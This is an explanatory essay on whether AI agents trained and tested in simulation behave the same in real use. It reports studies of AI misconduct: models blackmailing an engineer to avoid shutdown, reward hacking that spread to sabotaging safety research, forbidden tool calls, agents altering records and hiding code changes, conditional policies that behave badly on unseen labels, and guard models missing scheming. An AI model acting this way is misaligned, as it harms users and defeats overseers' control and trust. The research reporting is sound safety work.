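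A developer can simulate reactions by training a second model to play a customer who looks for loopholes over many conversations and remembers what worked. Running many copies against one mock payment service would expose the retry problem. These exercises are useful even if the simulator can't predict exactly what people will do, but it does need to include the ways people learn. For example, a simulated cheat who can't read a discount forum will miss whatever real cheats find there.

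### Inputs that do not exist yet

A simulator built this year can include next year's events only by luck. The shop's supplier may recall a kettle in March for a fault that engineers haven't discovered yet. A new law may give customers a right that has no name yet.

The reply is that the model must be able to handle a recall, but its training doesn't have to identify the kettle in advance. Invented recalls can teach it to read the notice, check the serial number and tell the customer to stop using the kettle. Simulators can also include changes in software. In one of Zhou and colleagues' disturbances, a tool returns a message that a parameter is no longer valid, and the model must adjust to a change made after it learned the tool.

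This reply seems right for events of a familiar kind, provided that somebody gives the model the notice. The shop therefore also needs a way to supply new information after release. The reply is weaker for events that change which kinds of events can occur. A simulator built before online marketplaces existed could have varied its shops endlessly without producing a complaint about a third-party seller.

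### A pattern that holds in all the data

Some failures can stay hidden even when the developer has plenty of realistic data. Suppose that in every training conversation, the phrase "approved by manager" appears only when a manager has approved a refund. A model could learn to pay when a manager has approved, or to pay whenever the phrase appears. Both rules give the right result on every training and held-out example. But if a customer types the phrase after release without a manager's approval, only the second rule pays the refund.

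In general, if two rules f and g satisfy f(x) = g(x) for every x in the available data, any score computed from that data is the same for both. More examples from the same source don't help, and real conversations don't help either if no customer has tried the trick yet. This is an argument against relying on *any* data gathered before release. Simulation has one advantage here, because a developer who suspects the pattern can break it on purpose.

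John Wentworth (2024) discussed a more far-reaching version of this worry in a LessWrong post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He thought his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, was about the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is roughly the claim that different minds studying the same world will arrive at concepts that translate into one another. If it is false, an AI might use a concept that matches "what the customer wants" throughout training but means something quite different elsewhere. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's view, that the hypothesis is false, about a 10–20% chance of being right.

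Yudkowsky replied that he expected some overlap in concepts such as electrons, but much less in concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as "easy to understand". More of his disagreement was about whether machine learning can "robustly point the AI in any builder-intended direction", which he doubted even if a good translation exists at training time. Wentworth shared that doubt. Someone arguing as devil's advocate in the same discussion gave the example of an AI that passes exams by working out which answer the grader will mark as correct. As long as the grader is right, nobody can tell from the marks whether the AI is doing this or knows the subject.

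There are decent reasons to be less worried. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so human concepts should be among the easiest for them to pick up. Many of the rules that fit the data are bizarre, but training doesn't choose among them at random. With ordinary products, if the model starts paying anyone who types a certain phrase, the business will notice it is losing money and fix the problem. These replies make a strange rule less likely or less harmful, but they don't give the developer a test that rules it out. Fixing problems after they appear also depends on the first failure doing little harm, which is true of a mistaken refund but less obviously true of wrong advice about a fire.

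### What a small gap can cost

Some simple arithmetic shows how much these omissions could matter. Let e be the share of real inputs that lie outside the simulator's coverage. Among the covered inputs, suppose that none is more than W times as common in reality as in simulation. If F is the failure rate in simulation, then

real failure rate ≤ (1 − e) × W × F + e.

The first part holds because a covered message that appears at most W times as often in reality as in simulation can cause at most W times as many failures. The second part assumes that the model fails on everything the simulator couldn't produce. The formula also assumes that a covered message is equally hard in both settings and has the same correct answer.

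With e = 1%, W = 3 and F = 0.1%, the limit is 0.99 × 3 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.3%. Most of it comes from the missing inputs. Even a perfect score in simulation would leave a limit of 1%, and more training on the same simulator can't lower it further.

The real failure rate may be far below the limit. In the earlier example, disputed charges rose from 10% of conversations to 40%, so W was 4. The model failed on 8.5% of simulated conversations, which gives a limit of 34% if the simulation missed nothing, but its real failure rate was 19%. If e is 1% and the model handles nine in ten of the uncovered messages correctly, the rest add only 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate. Much of the disagreement over simulation is about what fraction of uncovered messages a model will handle correctly, since supporters expect varied training to carry over to the missing cases and sceptics don't want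 to count on it.

High coverage is also not enough by itself. A program that types random characters has 100% coverage because it could eventually produce every possible customer message. But it would produce any sensible message so rarely that W would be extremely large and the limit would be uninformative.

The shop can use real messages to estimate a limit on e, though it can't work out e by inspecting its simulator. If it checks 300 messages at random and finds that the simulator could have produced all of them, it can be about 95% confident that e is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. This check requires real data and someone who can judge what the simulator could have produced, and the result may not hold if customers change their habits.

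Averages also conceal rare disasters. Suppose a serious failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and the simulator reproduces its cause at the real rate. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1 million simulated conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The test would miss the failure more than nine times out of ten. It would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of catching it, while a service that handles 10 million real conversations a month would have a 63% chance of encountering it in the first month.

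If the developer knows what triggers a rare failure, simulation is a very good way to find it. Making the trigger a hundred times more common raises the expected number of failures in a million conversations from 0.1 to 10, so the test will almost certainly find one. But if the simulator can't produce the trigger, the test will never find the failure, however many conversations it runs.

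## Do skills learned in simulation carry over to real tasks?

Supporters of simulation expect varied practice to help a model handle situations it never practised. Researchers can test this by training a model only in simulation and then trying it on something else, usually a benchmark that other people wrote, often with its own mock software. A higher score there shows that the model learned more than the quirks of its practice environments, but not that it can do a job for a paying customer. There is much less evidence about how such models perform in real jobs.

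### Practice in invented apps

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,000 practice environments and used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen3 models in 526 of them. They then tested the models on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 mostly tests whether a model calls the right tool with the right details. In τ²-bench, the model serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. MCP-Universe connects the model to real online services for tasks such as finding places and analysing finances.

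For comparison, they also tested the original models, copies trained on the same tasks with GPT-5 simulating the software's responses, and models trained with EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 coded environments. These are the success rates, in percent, for models with 8 billion weights:

| Extra training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| GPT-5 simulating the software | 52.53 | 31.30 | 6.15 |
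| EnvScaler's coded environments | 36.83 | 39.39 | 5.59 |
| The 526 coded environments | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |

Training in the 526 environments raised all three scores, although the gain on MCP-Universe was only eight or nine tasks out of about 180. EnvScaler did better with the simulated customers. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because its source tasks overlap with that benchmark.

Most of the improvement was on easy tasks. On BFCLv3, the model gained 26.7 points on tasks that needed the fewest tool calls and 1.1 points on those that needed the most. Its score on the hallucination tests fell from 76.4% to 70.8%, probably because the training reward penalised refusals. The practice environments contained no requests that the model should refuse, so always calling a tool worked well there but not elsewhere.

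*Agent-World* (2026), a similarly named paper from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, retested the same trained model and found a smaller benefit. The trained model scored 34.4% on τ²-bench, compared with 26.2% for the original model. But on BFCL V4, a newer version of the tool-calling test, the trained model scored 40.0% and the original 40.4%. Both scored 2.4% on MCP-Mark, a set of multi-step tasks.

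The interface may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues required every model to use the tools through two general commands, one to list them and one to call them. In a category in both versions of BFCL, the original model scored 59.6% with this interface but 90.2% in *Agent-World*'s test. Some of the apparent gain in skill may therefore have come from getting used to an unfamiliar interface.

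### Variety

The number of training environments made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights in only ten environments, its performance dropped severely, probably because it adapted too closely to them. Training in 100 environments improved performance substantially, and training in 526 improved it further.

*Agent-World* extended the range to 1,978 training environments. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with none to 38.5% with all 1,978. The score improved most between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, and additional environments helped less after that. The 18.4% matches the untrained model's score, so some of the rise may come from an earlier training stage, in which the model imitated 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model.

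More environments usually also means more tasks, so these results don't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating them in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, which used programming problems. Their model improved about as much with 25,000 real problems as with 81,000, and its progress soon levelled off in both cases. They then added 20,000 synthetic problems to the smaller set without increasing the total amount of training. The model trained on this mixed set did better than the one trained on 81,000 real problems on most of their programming measures.

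Synthetic problems inspired by random pieces of public code helped more than synthetic variations on the real problems, even though Sancaktar and colleagues matched the two sets for difficulty. This is good evidence that varied synthetic problems can help more than additional real ones of the same kind. Programming puzzles are an especially favourable case, though, because an invented puzzle is just as real as one from a contest, which is not true of an invented customer.

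### A detailed starting state

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a language world model simulates the environment, so it has to infer the computer's contents from a description. The Qwen Team tested this approach on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for scheduling, email, coding and managing files. The team extracted each user's request and the starting state, such as the installed programs, files and account settings, from a small number of recorded sessions. It then varied both to make 4,000 simulated environments.

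Training in these simulated environments raised the score of a model with 35 billion weights by 4.3 points on Claw-Eval (from 65.4 to 69.7) and by 7.1 points on QwenClawBench (from 47.9 to 55.0). Both benchmarks involve everyday computer work of the kind OpenClaw users do. The gains depended on the simulator. When the team instead used Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model not specially trained to simulate environments, the score rose by 1.3 points on Claw-Eval and fell by 0.1 on QwenClawBench.

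A second experiment, on tool use, compared simulation with and without detailed instructions to the simulator. The benchmarks were Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 applications, and MCPMark (written "MCP-Mark" above), which has 127 tasks.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated practice | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulation without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulation with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

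The instructions deliberately introduced problems, such as failed requests, results split across several pages and batch operations that only partly succeeded. With these instructions, the MCPMark score rose by 12.3 points over the original model and 9.2 over uncontrolled simulation. The improvement was uneven, with no gain on tasks involving GitHub, a code-sharing site, or Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser.

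The deliberate problems may not explain all of the gain, because the instructions also told the simulator what format to use and what state the software had to reach for the task to succeed. The Qwen Team attributes the failure of uncontrolled simulation to responses that lacked this grounding. If a mock order system invents a different delivery date each time the model looks, the model can't learn much from checking it. The experiment supports giving a simulator detailed instructions, but it doesn't separate the effect of harder conditions from that of more consistent ones.

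### Deliberate difficulty

*Qwen-AgentWorld* trained models entirely on invented search results about fictional worlds, then tested them on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which a model fills in a table with facts from the real web.

The score is an F1, which combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of the required answers that it found. Then

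F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the appliance shop wants five facts about each of 20 kettles, 100 facts in all. A model fills in 60 cells and gets 45 right. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 45%, and its F1 is about 56%. Filling in only the easiest cells would give high precision but low recall, while guessing would lower precision. WideSearch calculates F1 for individual cells ("item F1") and for whole rows.

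After practice in the fictional worlds, the 35-billion-parameter model's item F1 rose from 34.0% to 50.3%, and its row F1 from 13.7% to 24.2%. A much larger model's item F1 rose from 70.1% to 74.0%. The team also trained a copy of the smaller model on a live search engine, and its item F1 reached 45.6%, so the model apparently learned to search the real web better from invented search results than from real ones.

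That comparison covers only the first 60 training steps, so the model trained on live search might have caught up later. The two kinds of practice also differed in difficulty. The simulator had instructions to make its short search summaries hint at an answer without giving it in full, so the model had to open the pages. Over training, it went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4. The model trained on live search often found enough in the summaries, and went from 2.5 pages per task to 1.5.

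Opening more pages helps when the task is to complete a large table, but it would waste time if a customer only wanted to know when a shop closes. The result therefore seems to show that it is useful to train a habit the test rewards, and simulation made that habit easy to train. To compare fictional and real results directly, researchers would have to withhold answers in both.

### A poor imitation can still teach

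Web search is also what the simulator imitates worst. On the Qwen Team's fidelity test, the judge model's ratings run from 0 to 100, but they are not percentages of correct predictions. The larger simulator received:

- 68.5 for programming projects
- 68.2 for software tools
- 67.9 for desktop computers
- 57.7 for command-line terminals
- 51.0 for websites
- 37.8 for web search

All the other models in the comparison also had their lowest scores on search, none above 37.8. A terminal's output is largely determined by the commands so far and the files on the computer, so a capable model can often work it out. Search results, however, depend on what millions of people have published, and they keep changing. The judge also gives even a plausible prediction no credit for factual accuracy if it contradicts the real result.

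Training succeeded despite this low score because the worlds were fictional, so the search results didn't have to be accurate about the real web. They only had to agree with one another and resemble real search results in the ways that matter for searching. Errors would matter much more in a simulator of medical advice or tax law, because the model might learn the invented facts as well as the skill.

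Learning to predict an environment can itself improve a model's ability to act in one. The Qwen Team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict single responses from an environment, without letting it use tools. Its score then rose from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval and from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a command-line terminal. The training examples came from recorded interactions, so the result is better evidence for learning how software behaves than for practicing with invented software.

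### From copied apps to live ones

*GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice on copies of apps improves performance on the live versions. The study used mini-apps, which people use inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat for things like shopping and ordering food. For each of 969 training tasks, a language model rebuilt the part of the app that the task needed. An agent that works from screenshots practised on the copies, then attempted 149 different tasks in live apps, and people judged the results.

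The agent completed 55 of the live tasks (36.9%) before practicing on the copies and 63 (42.3%) afterwards. An agent trained on the live apps completed 61 (40.9%). With so few tasks, these results give little reason to prefer either kind of training, but cost is a much better reason to prefer the copies. The researchers estimate that one pass through training on live apps would cost more than $28,000, while generating all the copies, including those for testing, cost $302.

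Only about half of the improvement in simulation carried over to the live apps. Cao and colleagues also made simulated copies for the 149 test tasks, and on these the agent's success rate rose from 38.9% to 49.0%, a gain of 10.1 points, compared with 5.4 in the live apps. The gap between simulated and live success rates grew from 2.0 to 6.7 points. These gaps are approximate because a program scored the simulated tasks and people scored the live ones.

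If the shop's model improves by ten points with simulated customers, it would be unwise to count on the same gain with real ones, but a smaller gain may still be well worth having.

### A vending business, simulated and real

Unlike an app task, which has a clear request and is over in minutes, running a business requires many connected decisions over months and involves customers with their own aims. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has studied how models run businesses both in simulation and in the real world. In its Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices to try to make a profit.

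To see how such results carry over to the physical world, Andon Labs and Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, but for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and sold metal cubes at a loss.

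Customers also persuaded the model to give discounts. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of customers were staff, the model announced a plan to end discount codes, then began offering them again within days. The customers were not typical, since many tried to make the model misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. The shop was also partly simulated, because the model's emails reached no one outside the experiment and Andon Labs played the wholesaler.

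The shop did much better in the next phase. *Project Vend: Phase two* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that it expanded to New York and London and had few loss-making weeks by the end. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, given them customer records and a web browser, and shown them what each item had cost. It also made the model check prices and delivery times before quoting them, a step Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. With so many changes at once, the improvement can't be credited to the newer models alone.

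Another change was to add an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop was still giving money away.

Some of the remaining failures would be hard to anticipate. The AI managers were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed months earlier, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. During a vote on the AI chief executive's name, the shopkeeper announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Anthropic says that simulations "only get you so far". Futurism reports that a similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

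The second version of the simulation draws on lessons from real vending machine deployments and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. A model runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy would earn about $63,000. In a version where three models competed, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

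The real businesses have grown as well. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, though it gives no profit. According to Fortune (2026), the company now also runs shops and cafés, where a lead AI agent directs several others and hires people for the physical work. Early results from one shop were poor. Good Morning America reported that its AI manager had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken in $2,000 in revenue, while the rent was about $7,500 a month. One founder said the model could do each basic task but might lack some strategic ability needed to combine them.

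We can't use these figures to measure the sim-to-real gap, because that would require the same model to run the same business in both settings, and a shop with a lease is much harder to run than a vending machine. The project does support one of the sceptics' arguments, since its designers learned what to add to the simulation by watching a real business fail. But many of those failures were easy to simulate once somebody had seen them, which supports the sceptics' opponents.

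### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring ordinary paid work. It counts how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That figure doesn't show what newer models can do.

A rise in this score is better evidence of progress on real work than a rise in the score on an artificial test. Supporters of simulation would also expect this score to rise if developers' simulated training were working.

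However, the Index can't show what causes a gain. Successive models can differ in size, training text, the amount of real work they trained on, and the tools they use, as well as in simulated practice, so simulated practice could account for most of a rise in score or very little of it. To find out, a developer would have to take two copies of one model, give only one of them additional simulated practice, and test both on the same paid projects.

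## Does trained conduct carry over to unfamiliar situations?

Paid work tests a model's skill, or what it can do. A model that is excellent at issuing refunds can still issue ones it shouldn't, so a shop also cares about the model's conduct, meaning whether it tells customers the truth, refuses harmful requests and stays within its limits.

Conduct may carry over to new situations differently from skill, partly because mistakes of skill are easier to notice. If the model calls the refund tool incorrectly, it gets an error and can try again. But if it looks up a stranger's home address for a caller with a plausible story, the lookup succeeds and nothing in the order system marks the action as wrong. The model can rely only on its training to recognize the mistake.

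That training may also fit more than one rule, as with the phrase "approved by manager". A model trained to refuse refunds without a receipt could learn to guard against fraud or only to demand a receipt. The difference matters when a customer requests a refund for a toaster and says it started a fire that destroyed the receipt.

### The same examples, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, deliberately created this kind of ambiguity. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no broader value. Before the cheese chats, one copy had trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed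 them to American values.

The first copy later preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The experiment shows that models can learn different values from identical examples, but it can't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers caused it deliberately.

### Refusing in chat, acting with tools

Ordinary models show a related problem when they move from chat to using tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three forms: plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus pressure to misuse them. The researchers counted how often a model that had refused a harmful request in chat made a forbidden tool call for the matching request.

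Among five open models, the rate with tools and no extra pressure ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. The 10% is less reassuring than it looks because Command R rarely used tools, and every time it used one on a harmful request, the call was unsafe. The prompts with tools also named the tools, so some of the gap between prompts with and without tools may come from the wording. A safety reminder in the instructions cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

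Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The weaker pattern therefore seems to partly explain the unsafe calls, but strengthening it isn't enough to produce a careful agent.

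*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for cases in which a model made a forbidden tool call but also refused the request in words. It found 219 such cases even with instructions to check that each action was authorized. Some of these may be late refusals, because the study scored only the final message, after the tool calls had ended. A model might open patient records and then decline to pass them on, which is better than sharing them, but it has still opened them.

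Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own models. In one fictional test, a model working as an agent learns that it faces shutdown and could prevent this by blackmailing an engineer. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They considered whether the rest of the training was encouraging the behaviour, but found that conduct improved during reinforcement learning.

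Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring, for instance by tampering with a test instead of fixing the program. As Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues recount in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the researchers taught a model facts about such tricks and then trained it in environments where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Chat-style safety training then worked on chat-like tests but less well on agentic tasks. This model falls somewhere between an ordinary one and one built to fail, because it was trained in Anthropic's production training environments but the researchers had supplied the tricks.

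### Changing which behaviour appears

Safety training might leave a model's various ways of behaving intact and only change which one it shows. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, work this idea out mathematically and then build models that behave accordingly. They describe a model as a mixture of policies, or ways of acting:

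π_w(y | x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y | x).

Here x is the input, y is the response, π_i is one policy, and w_i is that policy's share, the chance that the model follows it. Each policy is conditional on the input, so it can behave well on some inputs and badly on others.

Suppose training can change only the shares. Let w_i be proportional to e^η_i, where η_i is a number that training adjusts. Let r_i be policy i's average reward on the training tasks, and R̄ the average for the whole mixture. Training that steadily raises the average reward changes each η_i at the rate

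w_i × (r_i − R̄).

Policies with above-average reward gain share relative to those with less, and eventually only those with the highest reward remain. The formula doesn't include behaviour outside the training tasks. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with the larger share increases its lead.

Barzdukas and colleagues put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of the same multiple-choice questions. One policy, Alice, answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B. The other, Bob, did the reverse. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 examples until it followed each policy about half the time.

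Reinforcement learning on A questions only, which rewarded correct answers regardless of the name, then led the model to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy, initially 40% on both sets, rose to 63% on A and fell to zero on B. Training on B instead led it to answer as Bob, with the opposite effect on accuracy. The original model had scored 65% before any of this training, so it already had the ability to answer.

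The effect also appeared in a version with 20 policies and six labels, where each policy was to answer questions under three of the labels. After training on three labels, the model scored about 60% on those and zero on the rest. In another version the labels were years. Training on 2025 questions fixed the refusals for 2025, and training on 2026 questions fixed those for 2026, so a developer checking only the latest batch would have seen steady progress. But the model still refused every question labelled 2027.

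These models had little chance of doing better because training had no well-behaved policy to select. No policy in the first mixture answered both A and B, and none in the last answered 2027. An ordinary model presumably has some tendency to behave well everywhere. On the training tasks, that tendency would receive the same reward as a tendency to behave well only on those tasks, so by the formula, whichever had the larger initial share would prevail. How often the bad outcome occurs in practice therefore depends on what the model is like before safety training, which these experiments don't measure.

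The labels are artificial too, but ordinary models do have cues. They can often recognise a test, and the name in a prompt can also be a cue. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in one of their tests a name other than Claude. They suspect that safety training had tied good conduct to the Claude character, and that the model partly fell back on what it had learned about AIs from fiction.

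### Documents about well-behaved AI

If a model's starting tendencies matter this much, a developer could try to improve them before safety training by training the model on text about AIs that behave well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a version of this on a model similar in size to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 synthetic documents in which AIs chose the right action, and another on 230,000 in which they chose the wrong one. A third copy saw neither set. The documents included mock news articles, lectures and film plots. All three copies then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

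On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on documents about good AIs first. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. In chat tests, the two document-trained copies mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On one of these tests, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. On agentic tests, such as programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores were indistinguishable.

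OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI conduct, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent for the model, which would help explain why bad examples didn't do more harm. It also says 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few.

Kutasov and colleagues had much better results with documents. Their documents discussed Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should behave and why) and included stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

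The results may disagree because documents need to be paired with examples of good conduct. Li and colleagues, who ran the cheese experiment, combined documents explaining the intended values with simple chats that demonstrated them. On tests like the blackmail scenario, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the chats alone reduced misconduct nearly as much. OpenAI's copies got documents without demonstrations. The studies also used different documents and models, so this explanation is plausible but not settled.

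### Broadening the training situations

A more direct remedy is to train good conduct in more situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes varying both the decisions a model faces and their settings. For example, a model might practise responding to a user who argues persuasively that it should copy itself outside its developer's control, in conversations with different lengths and details. The essay warns that this training could backfire if it contradicts the rest of the model's training. If a model has learned to seek power in a thousand other tasks, a few examples in which it says it never would may not have a lasting effect.

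Kutasov and colleagues found that the content of the training examples mattered more than their similarity to the test. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples closely resembling the blackmail test, in which the assistant always behaved well. The misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

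The researchers got the same improvement from a set of chats one twenty-eighth the size that looked nothing like the test. In these chats, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of conduct. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats, conduct on the blackmail-type tests improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

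Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI have the strongest evidence that trained conduct can carry over. They devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to realistic conversations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and caution. On 44 of 53 independent tests, the model did better than one that had the same amount of standard training, by an average of 9.1 percentage points.

In a stricter experiment, the extra conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating at programming. The improvement depended on the rewards. When the researchers kept the varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant gain on the tests they checked.

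Part of the improvement came with more refusals, which rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only answers in which neither model refused. It improved on 14 of the 16 tests built from real user data, where a model that had only learned to recognise tests should gain little. The average gain on those 16 tests was 3.6 points, so the benefit in real use may be smaller than the headline figure. Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that honesty about medicine and honesty about code may draw on one underlying tendency, which would be useful to developers but would make the tests less unfamiliar than they looked.

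However, each addition to the training may teach a model only how to handle that case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone afterwards. Yet in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Fixing one scenario evidently leaves others unfixed. Anthropic has since explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

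### Catching what training missed

To catch failures they didn't foresee, many developers use a guard model, a second model that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. The guard model has also learned from examples, so it too may miss unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

This is hard to test because commercial guard models have trained on so many failures that few are certain to be new to them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guards on a deliberately limited set of 85,164 conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests these guards on seven kinds of failure that the training set left out. They used another model to check that the set contained no examples of these failures.

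In four kinds of test conversation the whole situation was unusual, and in three an ordinary request received an unusual answer. For instance, every tool call in the training set succeeded, and every conversation with a tool call was safe. In one test set, a call fails or the tool doesn't exist, and the assistant pretends the call succeeded. In the shop example, the assistant would tell a customer that the refund is on its way after the payment system has rejected it.

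Feng and colleagues also tried adding detectors of unfamiliar text, which measure how unusual a conversation is instead of whether it is safe. One uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the guard's internal activity for the conversation, μ is the average for safe training conversations, and Σ describes how that activity normally varies. A departure in a direction that rarely varies counts for more. The combined monitor adds a multiple of the unfamiliarity score to the guard's own score.

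The table gives the share of unsafe conversations each monitor caught, using Gemma 2 9B and allowing false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Kind of failure | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that evade safeguards) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
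| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that average detection rose from 39% to nearly 46% across all failures, including familiar ones. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, it rose from about 31% to 39%. A small guard with a detector matched or beat a guard about 20 times larger without one. But the detectors barely helped with dishonest tool use, the failure the shop would most want to catch. The guards were deliberately given narrow training to test how they handle unfamiliar failures, so the figures don't measure how well commercial guards perform.

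Feng and colleagues also used the benchmark to test directly whether training on varied failures teaches a guard a broader idea of misconduct. For each kind of failure, they trained six guards, each on a different one of the other kinds, and counted a case as caught if any of the six caught it. They compared this with a single guard trained on all six other kinds, which should catch more if variety helps in this way. The single guard caught far more cases of scheming and hidden tool use, but about as many of most other kinds. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the single guard, because six guards together can raise more false alarms than one. Even so, the result supports the sceptics' view that a developer can't count on broad training to cover new kinds of failure.

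Detection can raise false alarms because most unusual conversations are harmless. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the share of misconduct it caught. The shop could send flagged conversations to its staff and add the harmless ones to the training data, but until it added them, nearly every Swahili-speaking customer would have to wait for a staff member.

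## Do simulated tests predict behaviour in real use?

The shop must decide whether to release its model before any real customer has used it, so it needs tests that predict what will happen after release. It can simulate customers and see how the model serves them, or replay conversations that real customers had with an earlier model. Researchers have compared both kinds of test with what people actually do.

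### People and simulated customers on the same tasks

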